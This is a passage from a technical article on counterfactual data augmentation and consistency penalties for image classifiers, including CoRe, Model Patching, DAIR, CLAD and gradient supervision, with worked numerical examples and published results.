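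Automatic names for the directions are a poor guide to what they change. In a test on railway cars, the direction named "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. The one named "bin" changed the body of the car, which is part of what makes it a freight car, so treating it as context would have been a mistake. Bender and colleagues therefore show a person several before-and-after pairs for each direction. The person decides once per direction whether it is context, which takes far less work than judging every image.

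### When the edit becomes a new cue

Editing tools leave traces, such as a hard edge around a pasted bird or an unusually smooth patch where an infilling network replaced part of the image. People may not notice these traces, but a classifier can use them if they help predict the label.

Suppose a developer makes up for a shortage of waterbirds on land by adding 1,000 composites of them to the training set, without adding any of landbirds. This weakens the link between background and class, but because every composite is a waterbird, a faint seam now predicts "waterbird" perfectly. Making composites of both classes at the same rate stops the seam from predicting the class. Pasting some birds back onto their own infilled backgrounds also helps, because a seam then doesn't reveal a change of habitat.

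Label-changing edits need more care because the edited image always has a different label from the original. If every edit removes the gull, the classifier can learn that smooth patches mean "no waterbird". One remedy is to cut out and fill a random piece of background in images that keep their bird, so that smooth patches occur with both labels. Where the editor generates the whole image, as with the CelebA portraits, one can also run the original through the editor with an instruction to change nothing. Training on the two generated images means that any damage done by the editor is in both, rather than in only one.

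### When the editor has to guess the context

Training on edited images can fall short even when each pair looks flawless. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider an editor, human or automatic, that guesses the most likely context of an example and then works out how the example would have looked in a different one. They call this a context-guessing machine and prove that training on its edits does not, in general, produce counterfactual invariance.

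The proof rests on a small numerical example. One can think of X as the brightness of an X-ray image, Z as the machine that took it, and U as an exposure setting that nobody recorded:

X = Z + 2U

Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An image can have X = 1 in two ways: Z = −1 and U = 1, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or Z = 1 and U = 0, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The editor uses the more likely pair, keeps U = 1 and switches the machine to Z = 1, which gives X = 1 + 2 = 3. The same method applies to the other three values of X.

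| Original X | History that the editor assumes | Edited X | Other possible history | Correct edit in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z = 1, U = 1 | 1 | None | |
| 1 | Z = −1, U = 1 | 3 | Z = 1, U = 0 | −1 |
| −1 | Z = 1, U = −1 | −3 | Z = −1, U = 0 | 1 |
| −3 | Z = −1, U = −1 | −1 | None | |

The editor's pairs link X = 3 with X = 1, and X = −1 with X = −3. A classifier that checks only whether X is positive gives the same answer to both images in every pair, so a consistency penalty on these pairs would be zero. But when U = 0, which happens for one image in five, switching the machine moves X between 1 and −1 and flips the prediction. The edits in the last column link 1 with −1. With them, all four values must receive the same output, as invariance requires.

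Mouli and colleagues also give an example in which a classifier should judge how helpful a product review is, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In the example, sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. An editor who takes a sarcastic positive review at face value will write a negative version of it, instead of the neutral review that the same person would have written about a product they liked.

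This example is weaker than the numerical one because, by the same rules, the editor would turn a neutral review into a positive one, which supplies the missing link. The gap therefore appears only if the training set has no neutral reviews with the same content.

Replacing a whole background mostly avoids the problem, because the result does not depend on the old background. The problem arises with edits that adjust an image from an assumed starting point, such as corrections for lighting, scanner or colour cast. If the dataset records which machine took each image, the editor does not need to guess the starting point. Otherwise, Mouli and colleagues recommend making a version for each likely context, or drawing the assumed context at random according to its probability. Under random drawing, an image with X = 1 in the example would get the edit to −1 a third of the time.

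### Checks before training

A large enough random sample from each group can reveal most of these faults. If 100 random pairs contain no bad ones, the true share of bad pairs is probably below 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. If the sample has only 20 pairs and none are bad, the share is probably below 14%.

1. Look at the two images side by side and note the reason for every rejection. Count the rejections by group, since an editor that often fails on blond men will leave the smallest group with the fewest usable pairs.
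2. Look at cut-outs on a plain backdrop and at filled backgrounds without their new objects. The bird should still have its bill and legs, with little of the old habitat around it, and no part of a bird should remain in the background.
3. Ask the editor to change nothing and compare the result with the original. Rasal and colleagues call this test composition. Any difference comes from the tool and not from the change of context.
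4. Reverse the edit and compare again, a test called reversibility. A CycleGAN can pass it despite turning sparrows into gulls, because its training rewards exactly this.
5. Confirm with a separate classifier that the context did change, and with another that the label did not. Both should come from data in which label and context are unrelated, or they may share the fault under repair. Read this result together with the previous two: one earlier editor in Rasal and colleagues' comparison preserved handwritten digits very well, but only 17% of its edits showed the digit requested.
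6. Train a small classifier to tell edited images from untouched ones. If it succeeds, make sure that edited images are equally common under every label.
7. Pick out images whose original context is uncertain, and check that the pairs include edits based on the less likely context too.

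## Adding a penalty for predictions that differ between edited versions

With a stock of checked pairs, a developer can add a consistency penalty to the loss. This term grows with the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two images of a label-preserving pair. If x is a photograph with label y, and x′ is the same photograph with an edited background, the loss is

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

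Here f is the network, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and D is a distance between two outputs. The weight λ sets how much the distance counts, and λ = 0 gives plain training. Most methods also add the classification loss on x′. According to *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022), training with the penalty is more sample-efficient in linear regression than training on the edited images as ordinary data. Most work puts the pairs into the loss, but the 2025 method of Surner and colleagues uses them for separate corrective updates.

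### A worked example with two cues

One can solve a model with only two weights by hand, which makes the effect of λ easy to see. Let the label y be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with both equally common. The object cue c measures how much the bird itself looks like a waterbird, and equals y plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The context cue b is 1 for water and −1 for land, and matches y in 90% of images, whatever the noise. The model's output is

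w_c·c + w_b·b

The sign of the output is the predicted class, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and y. An edit flips b but not c, so the output changes by 2w_b and the penalty is λ(2w_b)².

On average, c² is 2, b² is 1 and c·y is 1. The products c·b and b·y both average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average loss is therefore

2w_c² + w_b² + 1.6·w_c·w_b − 2w_c − 1.6w_b + 1 + 4λw_b²

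At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to w_c and w_b are both zero. After division by 2, this gives two equations:

2w_c + 0.8w_b = 1

0.8w_c + (1 + 4λ)w_b = 0.8

Their solution is w_b = 0.8 / (1.36 + 8λ) and w_c = (1 − 0.8w_b) / 2.

| λ | w_c (bird) | w_b | Pairs with two different predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 | 0.588 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.085 | 9% |
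| 10 | 0.496 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Limit of large λ | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Setting λ to 1 removes most of the weight on the background, and raising λ to 10 changes little. As the weight on the background falls, the weight on the bird rises, because the model compensates for the lost cue with the remaining one.

The penalty does not shrink w_c directly, but this holds only if the edit leaves the bird unchanged. If the two images in a pair instead show different birds of the same class, one on each background, the noise in c also differs and the penalty becomes λ(2w_c² + 4w_b²). At λ = 1, w_c is 0.225, less than half its value with clean pairs, and w_b is 0.124, higher than with clean pairs. No value of λ makes this model ignore the background. As λ grows, both weights approach zero, and w_b approaches 0.4 times w_c.

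### What to compare, and how

The penalty can compare two versions of an image by their features (the numbers in the last layer before the logits), logits, probabilities, or losses. Equal features imply equal logits, equal logits imply equal probabilities, and equal probabilities imply equal losses if the label is the same. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and with three classes, two images can have the same loss but different probabilities for the two wrong classes. Comparing features is therefore the strictest choice, and comparing losses is the loosest.

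The usual measure of the difference between two predicted probability distributions, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the sum over classes of p·log(p/q). It is zero only if p and q are equal, and swapping them usually changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of p and q from their mean. It is symmetric, and for two distributions it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

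The distances can rank the same two pairs in opposite order. The numbers at the top of the table below are the probabilities of "waterbird" that a two-class network gives to each image in a pair. The log-odds are the difference between the network's two logits.

| Distance | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.999 and 0.990 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of the probabilities | 0.09 | 0.00008 |
| KL divergence, KL(first‖second) | 0.23 | 0.007 |
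| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Squared difference of the log-odds | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The second pair's predictions hardly differ in probability, but their logits differ more than the first pair's. A penalty on logits therefore keeps pulling the two predictions together after the network is confident about both images. The network can also lower this penalty by shrinking all its logits. The effect of a given λ depends on the distance used. On the first pair, the squared log-odds penalty is about 50 times the Jensen–Shannon penalty.

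With several edited versions of each image, the penalty can be the average distance between their predictions or the variance of those predictions. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) reports that penalising differences between the predictions for different edits of one image improves generalisation. Another option is to try all the edits at each training step and use the one with the highest loss, which takes more computation.

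A developer also has to decide whether the gradient of the penalty flows through both outputs or only one, with the other held fixed as a target. In the two-cue example, if the output on the edited image is held fixed at each step, the background weight w_b falls to 0.588 / (1 + 2λ), but the bird weight w_c stays at 0.265 for every λ. This happens because b and c usually have the same sign in the original photographs, so an update that lowers the output on water backgrounds also holds down the weight on the bird. Letting the gradient flow through both outputs avoids this problem. Choosing at random which output to hold fixed also avoids it, and for a squared difference this has the same average effect as letting the gradient flow through both with λ halved.

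### CoRe: variance within sets of related images

Conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen first posted in 2017, extends the squared difference from pairs to sets of any size. Some training images carry an identifier, such as the name of the person in a portrait or the number of the original photograph for an edited copy. Images with the same label and identifier form one set. The label has to match because, in a task such as detecting glasses, one person may wear them in some portraits and not in others. An image without an identifier forms its own set.

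For m sets, of which set j contains n_j images, the penalty is

C = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_{i in set j} (f(x_i) − mean_j)²

where mean_j is the average output in set j. In words, C is the variance of the outputs within a set, averaged over all sets. In practice f(x_i) stands for the logits. For a pair, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so in the two-cue example C would be w_b² instead of 4w_b². Sets of one image add nothing to the sum but still count in m, which means that the penalty weakens as the share of images with a partner falls. A value of λ that worked for fully paired data may be much too small when only one image in 40 has a partner.

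The second form of the penalty uses the variance of the loss on each image instead of the variance of the logits. Either form can use the standard deviation in place of the variance. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared all four versions on 289 portraits of ten people, in which the network had to detect glasses. The test error was between 15.1% and 15.6% with the penalties and 18.1% without. The differences among the four versions were not statistically significant.

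The first of two theorems about the penalty covers logistic regression on images to which q style features (context that outside influences can change) contribute linearly. Each style feature must affect the image in its own way and vary in the training data, and the sets must supply at least q partner images. Then, as the training set grows, CoRe with an infinitely large λ approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style changes, while plain training has an infinite worst-case loss.

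An infinite λ forces the model to give both images of a pair the same output, so its weights must ignore the direction in which the two images differ. If the pairs differ in q independent directions, the weights cannot use any style feature. In a deep network the effect of style is not linear, so the number of style features does not determine how many pairs to collect.

The second theorem covers finite λ. Let ξ be the largest shift in style to guard against, measured as the average squared shift relative to the variance of style within a set. Then

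worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ · (average standard deviation of the loss within a set)

The matching penalty weight is λ = √ξ. A λ of 0.5 guards against a shift of about half the standard deviation found within sets, and larger expected shifts require a larger λ. The approximation holds when shifts are small, variation within sets is small and data is unlimited. It applies to a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss, but most of the experiments penalise the variance of the logits, so the theorem can't be used to set λ in those experiments.

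In the main experiment with glasses, the spurious context was image quality. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the CelebA portraits of people with glasses more heavily, which people can barely see, and left the other portraits unchanged. A five-layer network with plain training misclassified 2% of test images with the same pattern and 65% of test images with the pattern reversed, where the portraits without glasses had the lower quality.

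CoRe then used other photographs of the same people wearing glasses, with 5,000 partner images in a training set of 20,000. The error rose to 13% on the usual images and fell to 28% on the shifted ones. When each portrait was instead paired with a recompressed copy of itself, the error on shifted images fell further, to 13%. The copies did not help training without the penalty, because each one added another low-quality picture of someone with glasses.

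Two photographs of one person differ in pose, light and expression as well as in compression, and some of those differences probably affect how visible the glasses are. The penalty then suppresses useful features along with image quality, as in the two-cue example with different birds. This reading also fits the results for telling men from women when glasses were the spurious cue. CoRe cut the error on shifted images from 39% to 24%, but treating all images of one gender as a single set, which penalizes different outputs for different people, brought no improvement.

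The partner images also need to be balanced between the classes. In the 24% result, half of the 500 partner images showed men. When all of them showed men, CoRe's error on shifted images was 36%, still lower than the 49% from plain training on the same data.

### Model Patching: agreement between generated versions

In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) use CycleGANs to translate each image into every context that occurs with its class. For k contexts this gives k generated versions, x̃₁ to x̃ₖ. The penalty compares the network's output probabilities on each version with their average m:

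m = (1/k) Σ_z f(x̃_z)

self-consistency = (1/k) Σ_z KL(f(x̃_z)‖m)

translation consistency = KL(f(x)‖m)

penalty = ½ (self-consistency + translation consistency)

The self-consistency term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's predictions on the generated versions. Goel and colleagues consider it the more important term. The translation term penalizes differences between those predictions and the prediction on the original photograph, so the network also learns to ignore flaws left by the generator.

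The theorem shows that, for ideal versions of an image that differ only in context, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions equals the mutual information between prediction and context, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For two contexts, the self-consistency term and the CycleGAN's own loss together bound this quantity from above. Both must be small, so a penalty near zero doesn't guarantee anything about real photographs if the translations are poor.

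On Waterbirds, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 72.7% for plain training and 83.8% for the group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. The gain cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because Goel and colleagues also changed the classification loss to count only the context with the highest loss for each class. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages appeared only beside benign lesions, accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% to 78.9%.

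An experiment with different pairs and penalty weights, again on Waterbirds, isolates the penalty better. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Pairs | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images of one class in different contexts | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Generic edits (rotations, flips, masked patches and others) | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CycleGAN edits | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
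| CycleGAN and generic edits together | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

Pairs of different birds did badly at every λ, as expected from the two-cue example. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) argues that λ can reasonably grow without limit when the edits do not alter the label. The CycleGAN row is consistent with this up to λ = 200. The same weight did harm with the generic edits, which include colour changes that can remove information about the bird. But a fair comparison should use the best λ for each method, and on that basis the CycleGAN edits led the generic ones by only half a point. Targeted edits therefore had only a small advantage on this dataset, given how much more work they take.

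### DAIR: agreement between losses

Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, compare only the losses on the two images. Their method, DAIR, minimises

½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)²

where ℓ is the loss on the original and ℓ′ the loss on the edited image. Because each loss uses its own image's label, the labels can differ, so DAIR, unlike a penalty on differing outputs, also works with label-changing edits. The price is a weaker constraint, since two images can have the same loss even if the network is equally wrong about both.

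The square roots make the penalty weak while the losses are large. Suppose the two losses are 2 and 3, as they might be early in training. Their plain difference is 1, but the DAIR penalty is only 0.10. If the losses are 0.01 and 1.01, the difference is still 1, but the penalty is 0.82. The network can therefore learn to classify the original images first, and the penalty for a given difference between the losses grows as it improves.

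Huang and colleagues tested background edits on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. They trained on pairs containing an original image and a version with the same object against a random background.

| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.4% | 38.6% |
| KL penalty on the outputs | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| DAIR | 72.9% | 63.5% |

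DAIR did better on the original images and the KL penalty did better on random backgrounds, each by about 2 points. So for edits that preserve the label, DAIR lost little accuracy by using the looser comparison of losses. Its clearest advantage is in tasks where the edit changes the correct answer, such as counting the zebras in a picture after one has been removed.

### CLAD: pulling pairs together and pushing other images apart

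The penalties so far only draw outputs together. Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, add an opposing force through a contrastive loss, which makes the features of some images more alike and those of others less alike. The features of an original image are x. Those of its positive partner x⁺ come from the same object on a background from another class. The negative partners x₁⁻ to x_N⁻ are images of other classes of object whose backgrounds come from the original's class. If the original shows a dog, the positive may be the same dog under water, and a negative may be a fish on a background from a dog photograph. The contrastive term is

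−log [ e^{s(x, x⁺)/τ} / ( e^{s(x, x⁺)/τ} + Σᵢ e^{s(x, xᵢ⁻)/τ} ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors and τ is a constant, 0.2 in the experiments. The term is small when x is much closer to its positive than to any negative. If the network gave every image the same features, all similarities would be equal, and with the 32 negatives that CLAD uses the term would be log 33, or 3.5. Constant features, which bring the other penalties to zero, are therefore costly here.

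CLAD keeps the features of recent positives in queues sorted by the class of their background, because making 32 negatives for every image would take too much computation. For example, the features of a dog placed on a fish background enter the "fish" queue and later serve as a negative for photographs of fish.

On ImageNet-9, plain training scored 96.0% on the original images and 73.4% on images with random backgrounds. CLAD scored 95.9% and 87.5%, and CLAD+, a variant that adds the classification loss on the positives, scored 95.6% and 89.3%. Huang and colleagues reported much lower scores on the same test, but the two methods can't be ranked against each other because the gap is at least partly due to CLAD starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Using negatives with matched backgrounds helped modestly. When the negatives had random backgrounds instead, accuracy on random-background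 images fell by 2.2 points for CLAD and 0.2 points for CLAD+.

### Which distance works best

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) made the widest direct comparison in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. They tested six distances between logits on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The edits removed fine texture, rotated the image or changed its contrast. For each distance, they tried eight penalty weights between 10⁻⁷ and 1 and kept the one with the highest worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies all its edited versions correctly. The table shows this accuracy on CIFAR-10.

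| Distance between logits | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 79.4% | 51.1% | 83.4% |
| Absolute difference | 79.1% | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 76.8% | 49.4% | 82.8% |
| A second network that tells edited from original | 77.3% | 47.7% | 80.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 76.8% | 47.0% | 80.7% |
| KL divergence | 75.6% | 46.6% | 79.5% |

The squared difference came first for all three edits, but it led the absolute difference by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is less than the spread between runs for rotation and contrast. It also had the lowest accuracy of the six on unedited images for texture and rotation, so it gained part of its lead by giving up accuracy on those images. The KL divergence gave lower worst-case accuracy on texture and rotation than using the edited images as ordinary data with no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues also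 report that comparing probabilities, or features from one layer before the logits, gave substantially worse results, but they give no figures.

Rotation and contrast changes are simple and uniform, and the results from background edits do not clearly match. The KL penalty did slightly better than DAIR on random backgrounds. When Goel and colleagues replaced their penalty with ordinary KL divergence, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.8 points. Neither group tried a squared difference of logits. CLAD worked well on features, but it used a contrastive loss. The squared difference of logits is a sensible default because it is simple and did well where researchers tested it. The quality of the pairs and the value of λ appear to matter more than the choice of distance.

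A related choice is how many edits to use. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images rotated up to 60 degrees in either direction. Plain training reached 45.4% accuracy on average. Pairing each image with a version rotated by a fixed 60 degrees raised this to 66.5%, and pairing it with whichever rotation had the highest loss at that step raised it to 71.1%. Unlike rotations, backgrounds have no obvious extreme that can represent the milder cases, which is a reason to draw a new background for each pair instead of reusing the same two, such as a forest and a lake.

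### What goes wrong, and how the training curves look

A network that gives every image the same output has zero consistency penalty, so only the classification loss penalizes it. In the two-cue example with clean pairs, where w_c rises to 0.5, this is not the best solution for any λ, but a network can still get stuck there. On handwritten digits with the texture edit, the KL penalty of Wang, Huang and colleagues averaged 68.7% accuracy over three runs, with a spread of 41 points. This is about what we would expect if two runs succeeded and the third stayed near 10%, the accuracy of guessing.

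If the classifier collapses to giving the same output for every image, the penalty drops to almost zero in the first steps, while the classification loss levels off at log K for K equally common classes, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. The failure can be harder to notice when some classes are more common than others. On the Waterbirds training set, constant outputs can bring the loss down to 0.54 with 77% accuracy, but the worst-group accuracy is zero.

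It also helps to plot a third curve, showing the variance of the average output between sets. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen divide the variance within sets by this variance between sets. The variance within sets should fall much more than the variance between them if the penalty is working as intended. If both fall towards zero, the network's output is becoming less sensitive to differences between birds as well as between backgrounds.

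A large λ early in training can also slow the learning of features that the penalty does not target. In the two-cue example, ordinary gradient descent is stable with step sizes up to 0.41 when λ = 0. When λ = 100, the steep penalty on w_b limits the step size to about 0.0025, which also shrinks every update of w_c, the weight on the bird. At that limit, the model needs about 70 updates to halve the remaining error in w_c. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight reduce this problem, but they may help less in deep networks, which do not keep object and context in separate weights.

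Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for DAIR with logistic regression. Their bound on the gradient remaining after a given number of steps grows linearly with λ, so when λ is large, doubling it can require four times as many steps for the same guarantee. On rotated digits, classifiers still trained successfully at large λ with DAIR and the KL penalty. With the other penalties they tried, including the plain difference of losses, accuracy ended at 10%, and changing the step size did not help.

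At first, stalled and collapsed runs both have a tiny penalty and a nearly flat classification loss. A stalled run's classification loss eventually falls, though, or falls soon after someone lowers λ. Plotting a run with λ = 0 on the same axes shows the delay. DAIR's square roots automatically weaken the penalty at the start. With any other distance, a developer can start with λ near zero and raise it once the classification loss has started to fall.

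The final value of λ still needs tuning, and published values do not transfer between methods. The best λ ranged from 0.2 to 100 across the tasks of Huang and colleagues, and was 200 for the CycleGAN edits on Waterbirds. For CLAD it was 1, and accuracy fell at higher values. Huang and colleagues show why an enormous λ is seldom necessary. With K classes, a network whose weights are all zero has no penalty and a classification loss of log K, so the network that minimizes DAIR's total loss has a total loss of at most log K. Its average penalty before weighting is therefore at most log K / λ. For nine classes and λ = 10, this limit is 0.22, so raising λ to 100 can reduce the average penalty by at most 0.22. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest λ that does not considerably raise the loss on validation images.

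Wang, Machiraju and colleagues tested their background-trained networks on images with altered texture and found that the background training had barely helped. Accuracy was 54.3% for CLAD and 53.7% for CLAD+, against 53.6% for plain training. Training on texture edits instead raised accuracy on the altered textures to 74.4%. It also raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 73.4% to 78.9%, possibly because the object's shape remains a usable cue after both changes.

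A network trained to give matching predictions for an object on two backgrounds can still rely on the background when no object is present. When the object was removed from the original image, CLAD still predicted its class for 31% of images, compared with 43% for plain training and 11% for random guessing among nine classes. Every pair in the penalty contains an object, so the penalty does not constrain the network's predictions on backgrounds alone.

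This problem doesn't show up in the ordinary training curves, because the classification loss and the penalty both fall as they should. The penalty can also be low on new pairs with the same kind of edit. In one of the small CelebA experiments, CoRe's penalty ended at 0.01 on the training portraits and 0.70 on portraits of new people, compared with 18.9 on the new portraits under plain training. To detect the problem, a developer has to compute the penalty during training on held-out pairs with an edit that the training pairs lack, and plot it separately. If that curve stays flat while the training penalty falls, the network has learned to ignore only the kind of change in the training pairs.

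## Gradient supervision from edits that change the label

A consistency penalty does not constrain what the network predicts for an empty lake. Label-changing edits can provide that constraint, because they show the same lake with and without the gull.

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that simply adding the edited images to the training set wastes information, because training shuffles the images and the loss then treats each original and its edit as unrelated examples. Their method, gradient supervision, keeps each pair together and uses the difference between the two images to supervise the classifier's input gradient.

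### The loss and its sign

Let x₁ be the image with the object, x₀ the image without it, and f the network's score for the object's class. Write d = x₁ − x₀ for the difference between the images, and g for the gradient of f with respect to the input at one of them. The loss is

L_GS = 1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the difference. The loss is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ · L_GS.

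The difference has to point towards the class whose score is differentiated. Teney and colleagues define the target at each image as its partner minus the image. That is right at x₀, where a step towards the partner should raise the score. At x₁ the step towards the partner removes the object and should lower the score, so the sign has to change there. Their derivation also has one difference the wrong way round. Anyone writing new code should check on a few pairs that the trained network's score rises after a small step from x₀ along d. With the sign reversed, the loss would push the score down when the object appears, which works against the classification loss.

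With several classes, f should be the logit of one class rather than its softmax probability. The softmax probability of "waterbird" also falls when the logit for "landbird" rises, so its gradient mixes the evidence for both. Teney and colleagues apply the loss only to a class that one image of the pair shows, such as "person" when the edit removed a person from a street scene.

L_GS contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the network's weights. These second-order derivatives require two extra backward passes for every batch of images. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a training step would take a little over twice as long as one without L_GS.

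In the two-cue example from the previous section, plain training gave weights of 0.265 on the bird and 0.588 on the background. Because the model is linear, its input gradient equals these weights for every image. An edit that turns a landbird into a waterbird on the same background raises the bird cue by 2, so d = (2, 0). The cosine between the gradient and d is 0.265 / 0.645 = 0.41, and the loss is 0.59. The loss is zero only when the background weight is zero and the bird weight is positive. Adding this loss to the classification loss on the original images changes the weights to 0.483 and 0.143 at λ = 1, and to 0.500 and 0.019 at λ = 10. The consistency penalty led to the same end point.

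In this example, adding the edited images as ordinary data would also work if every photograph had an edited partner, because each background would then appear equally often with each label. If only 7% of the photographs had partners, the background weight would still be 0.459. Gradient supervision works with a single pair here only because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so each pair mainly constrains the network near its own two images.

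### The input was a feature vector

In the image experiments of Teney and colleagues, x is the set of features that an existing network extracted from each picture. For the main experiment, they averaged these features over the picture to get a single list of 2,048 numbers. Only a small classifier on top, with three layers of 64 units and an output layer, learned from the pairs, so the extra backward passes took little compute. But if the fixed network has already blended the gull with the lake in its features, a better gradient in the small classifier can't fully separate them.

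Working with pixels would change the meaning of the loss. The difference d would be zero outside the bird, and within the bird it would be the gull's colours minus those of the water that replaced the gull. For the loss to be zero, the gradient would have to look like this difference image, pixel for pixel. This is an odd requirement for a bird classifier, since the same gull in shade would then need a different gradient.

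*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) steers the gradients of image classifiers for another purpose, to test whether this protects them against tiny malicious changes to their input. It takes the target directions from diffusion models because there is no clear way to observe the "right" gradient at an image. Edited pairs would also provide targets, but the results of Teney and colleagues don't show how well these targets would work on pixels.

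### What the first-order argument supports

Teney and colleagues justify the loss with a Taylor expansion. For two images that are close together,

f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ g · d

The two images have different labels, so their scores should differ as much as possible. For a gradient g of a given length, g · d is largest when g and d point in the same direction, and minimizing the loss moves g toward that alignment.

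The approximation is reliable only when the two images in a pair are numerically close. Teney and colleagues define a pair by a minimal change in meaning, but a small change in meaning can greatly change the input values. Suppose the score along the straight line from x₀ to x₁ is t − t², where t runs from 0 to 1. The slope at x₀ is 1, so the approximation predicts a rise of 1, but the true rise is zero. If the second image were only a tenth of the way along the line, the predicted rise would be 0.1 and the true rise 0.09. When both images are in the training set, the classification loss penalizes the model for failing to score x₁ higher than x₀. This is a good reason to also use the edited images as ordinary training data, as Teney and colleagues did.

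The cosine also ignores the length of the gradient. A network that responds to the gull a thousand times more weakly has the same cosine loss, so the classification loss has to determine how strong the response is.

A more serious gap is that the Taylor argument doesn't justify ignoring the background. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to d adds nothing to g · d, so a network could respond strongly to the lake and still satisfy the approximation. The loss discourages this only because it divides by the full length of g, which adds the assumption that nothing the edit left unchanged should affect the score. This assumption is right for the lake but wrong for any part of the bird that the edit missed.

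### Removing objects from COCO

In the main image experiment, the network had to list which of 80 object classes appeared in each COCO photograph. Some objects, such as people and dining tables, often appear together, so a network can report a person whenever it finds a table. Another group had already used an infilling network to remove selected objects from copies of the photographs. Each removal makes one label wrong and leaves the others correct.

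Teney and colleagues trained on about 322,000 original and edited images. They tested on 3,361 originals, 3,361 edited images and a "hard" subset of 614 edited images, which show combinations of classes that never occur in the training set. They measured mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precision for each of the 80 classes. A class's average precision is high if the network gives higher scores to the test images that contain the class than to those that don't.

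| Training | Original images | Edited images | Hard edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Edited images added | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Edited images and gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| The same, with random pairings | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

On the edited images, the added data improved results by 5.9 points, and gradient supervision added another 1.2. Part of the 5.9-point gain may come from the network having learned what filled patches look like, since the same infilling method produced the edited images for training and testing. On the hard images, gradient supervision added 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 from the added data.

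All the gains from gradient supervision are below 2 points, and Teney and colleagues don't report how much the COCO results vary between training runs. Some of the 80 classes probably appear in only a handful of the 614 hard images, so a few changes in the ranking could move the mean noticeably. I would treat these gains as promising but unconfirmed.

As a control, the random pairings keep the loss but replace each image's true partner with an unrelated image. The results are within 0.3 points of those without gradient supervision, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary constraint on the gradient's direction would have helped, for instance by reducing overfitting. The control doesn't show whether a second run would reproduce the gain.

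Teney and colleagues report the penalty weight, λ, only for their two text tasks. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best λ was 20, and random pairings reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best λ was 0.01, and random pairings changed accuracy by about 3 points at most. Random pairings had so little effect on COCO that the gradient loss probably had little weight there. The two published values differ by a factor of 2,000, so neither is a sensible default for a new task.

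Teney and colleagues also tested networks that answer questions about pictures. They used the VQA-CP dataset, in which the link between a question's first words and its answer changes between training and testing. They edited pictures by masking the parts that people had looked at, so that no answer remained correct. Gradient supervision raised the test accuracy of the stronger of two existing models from 46.0% to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes/no questions, where they warn of extremely high variance. The weaker model handled only questions that were neither yes/no nor counting questions, and its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.7%.

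### A flat response along context, a rising one along the object

A consistency penalty trains the classifier to keep its response flat when the context changes. Gradient supervision trains the response to rise when the object appears and, because its loss uses a cosine, to stay flat in every other direction. With 2,048 features, one background pair penalizes a response along one direction, while one object pair penalizes it along all but one.

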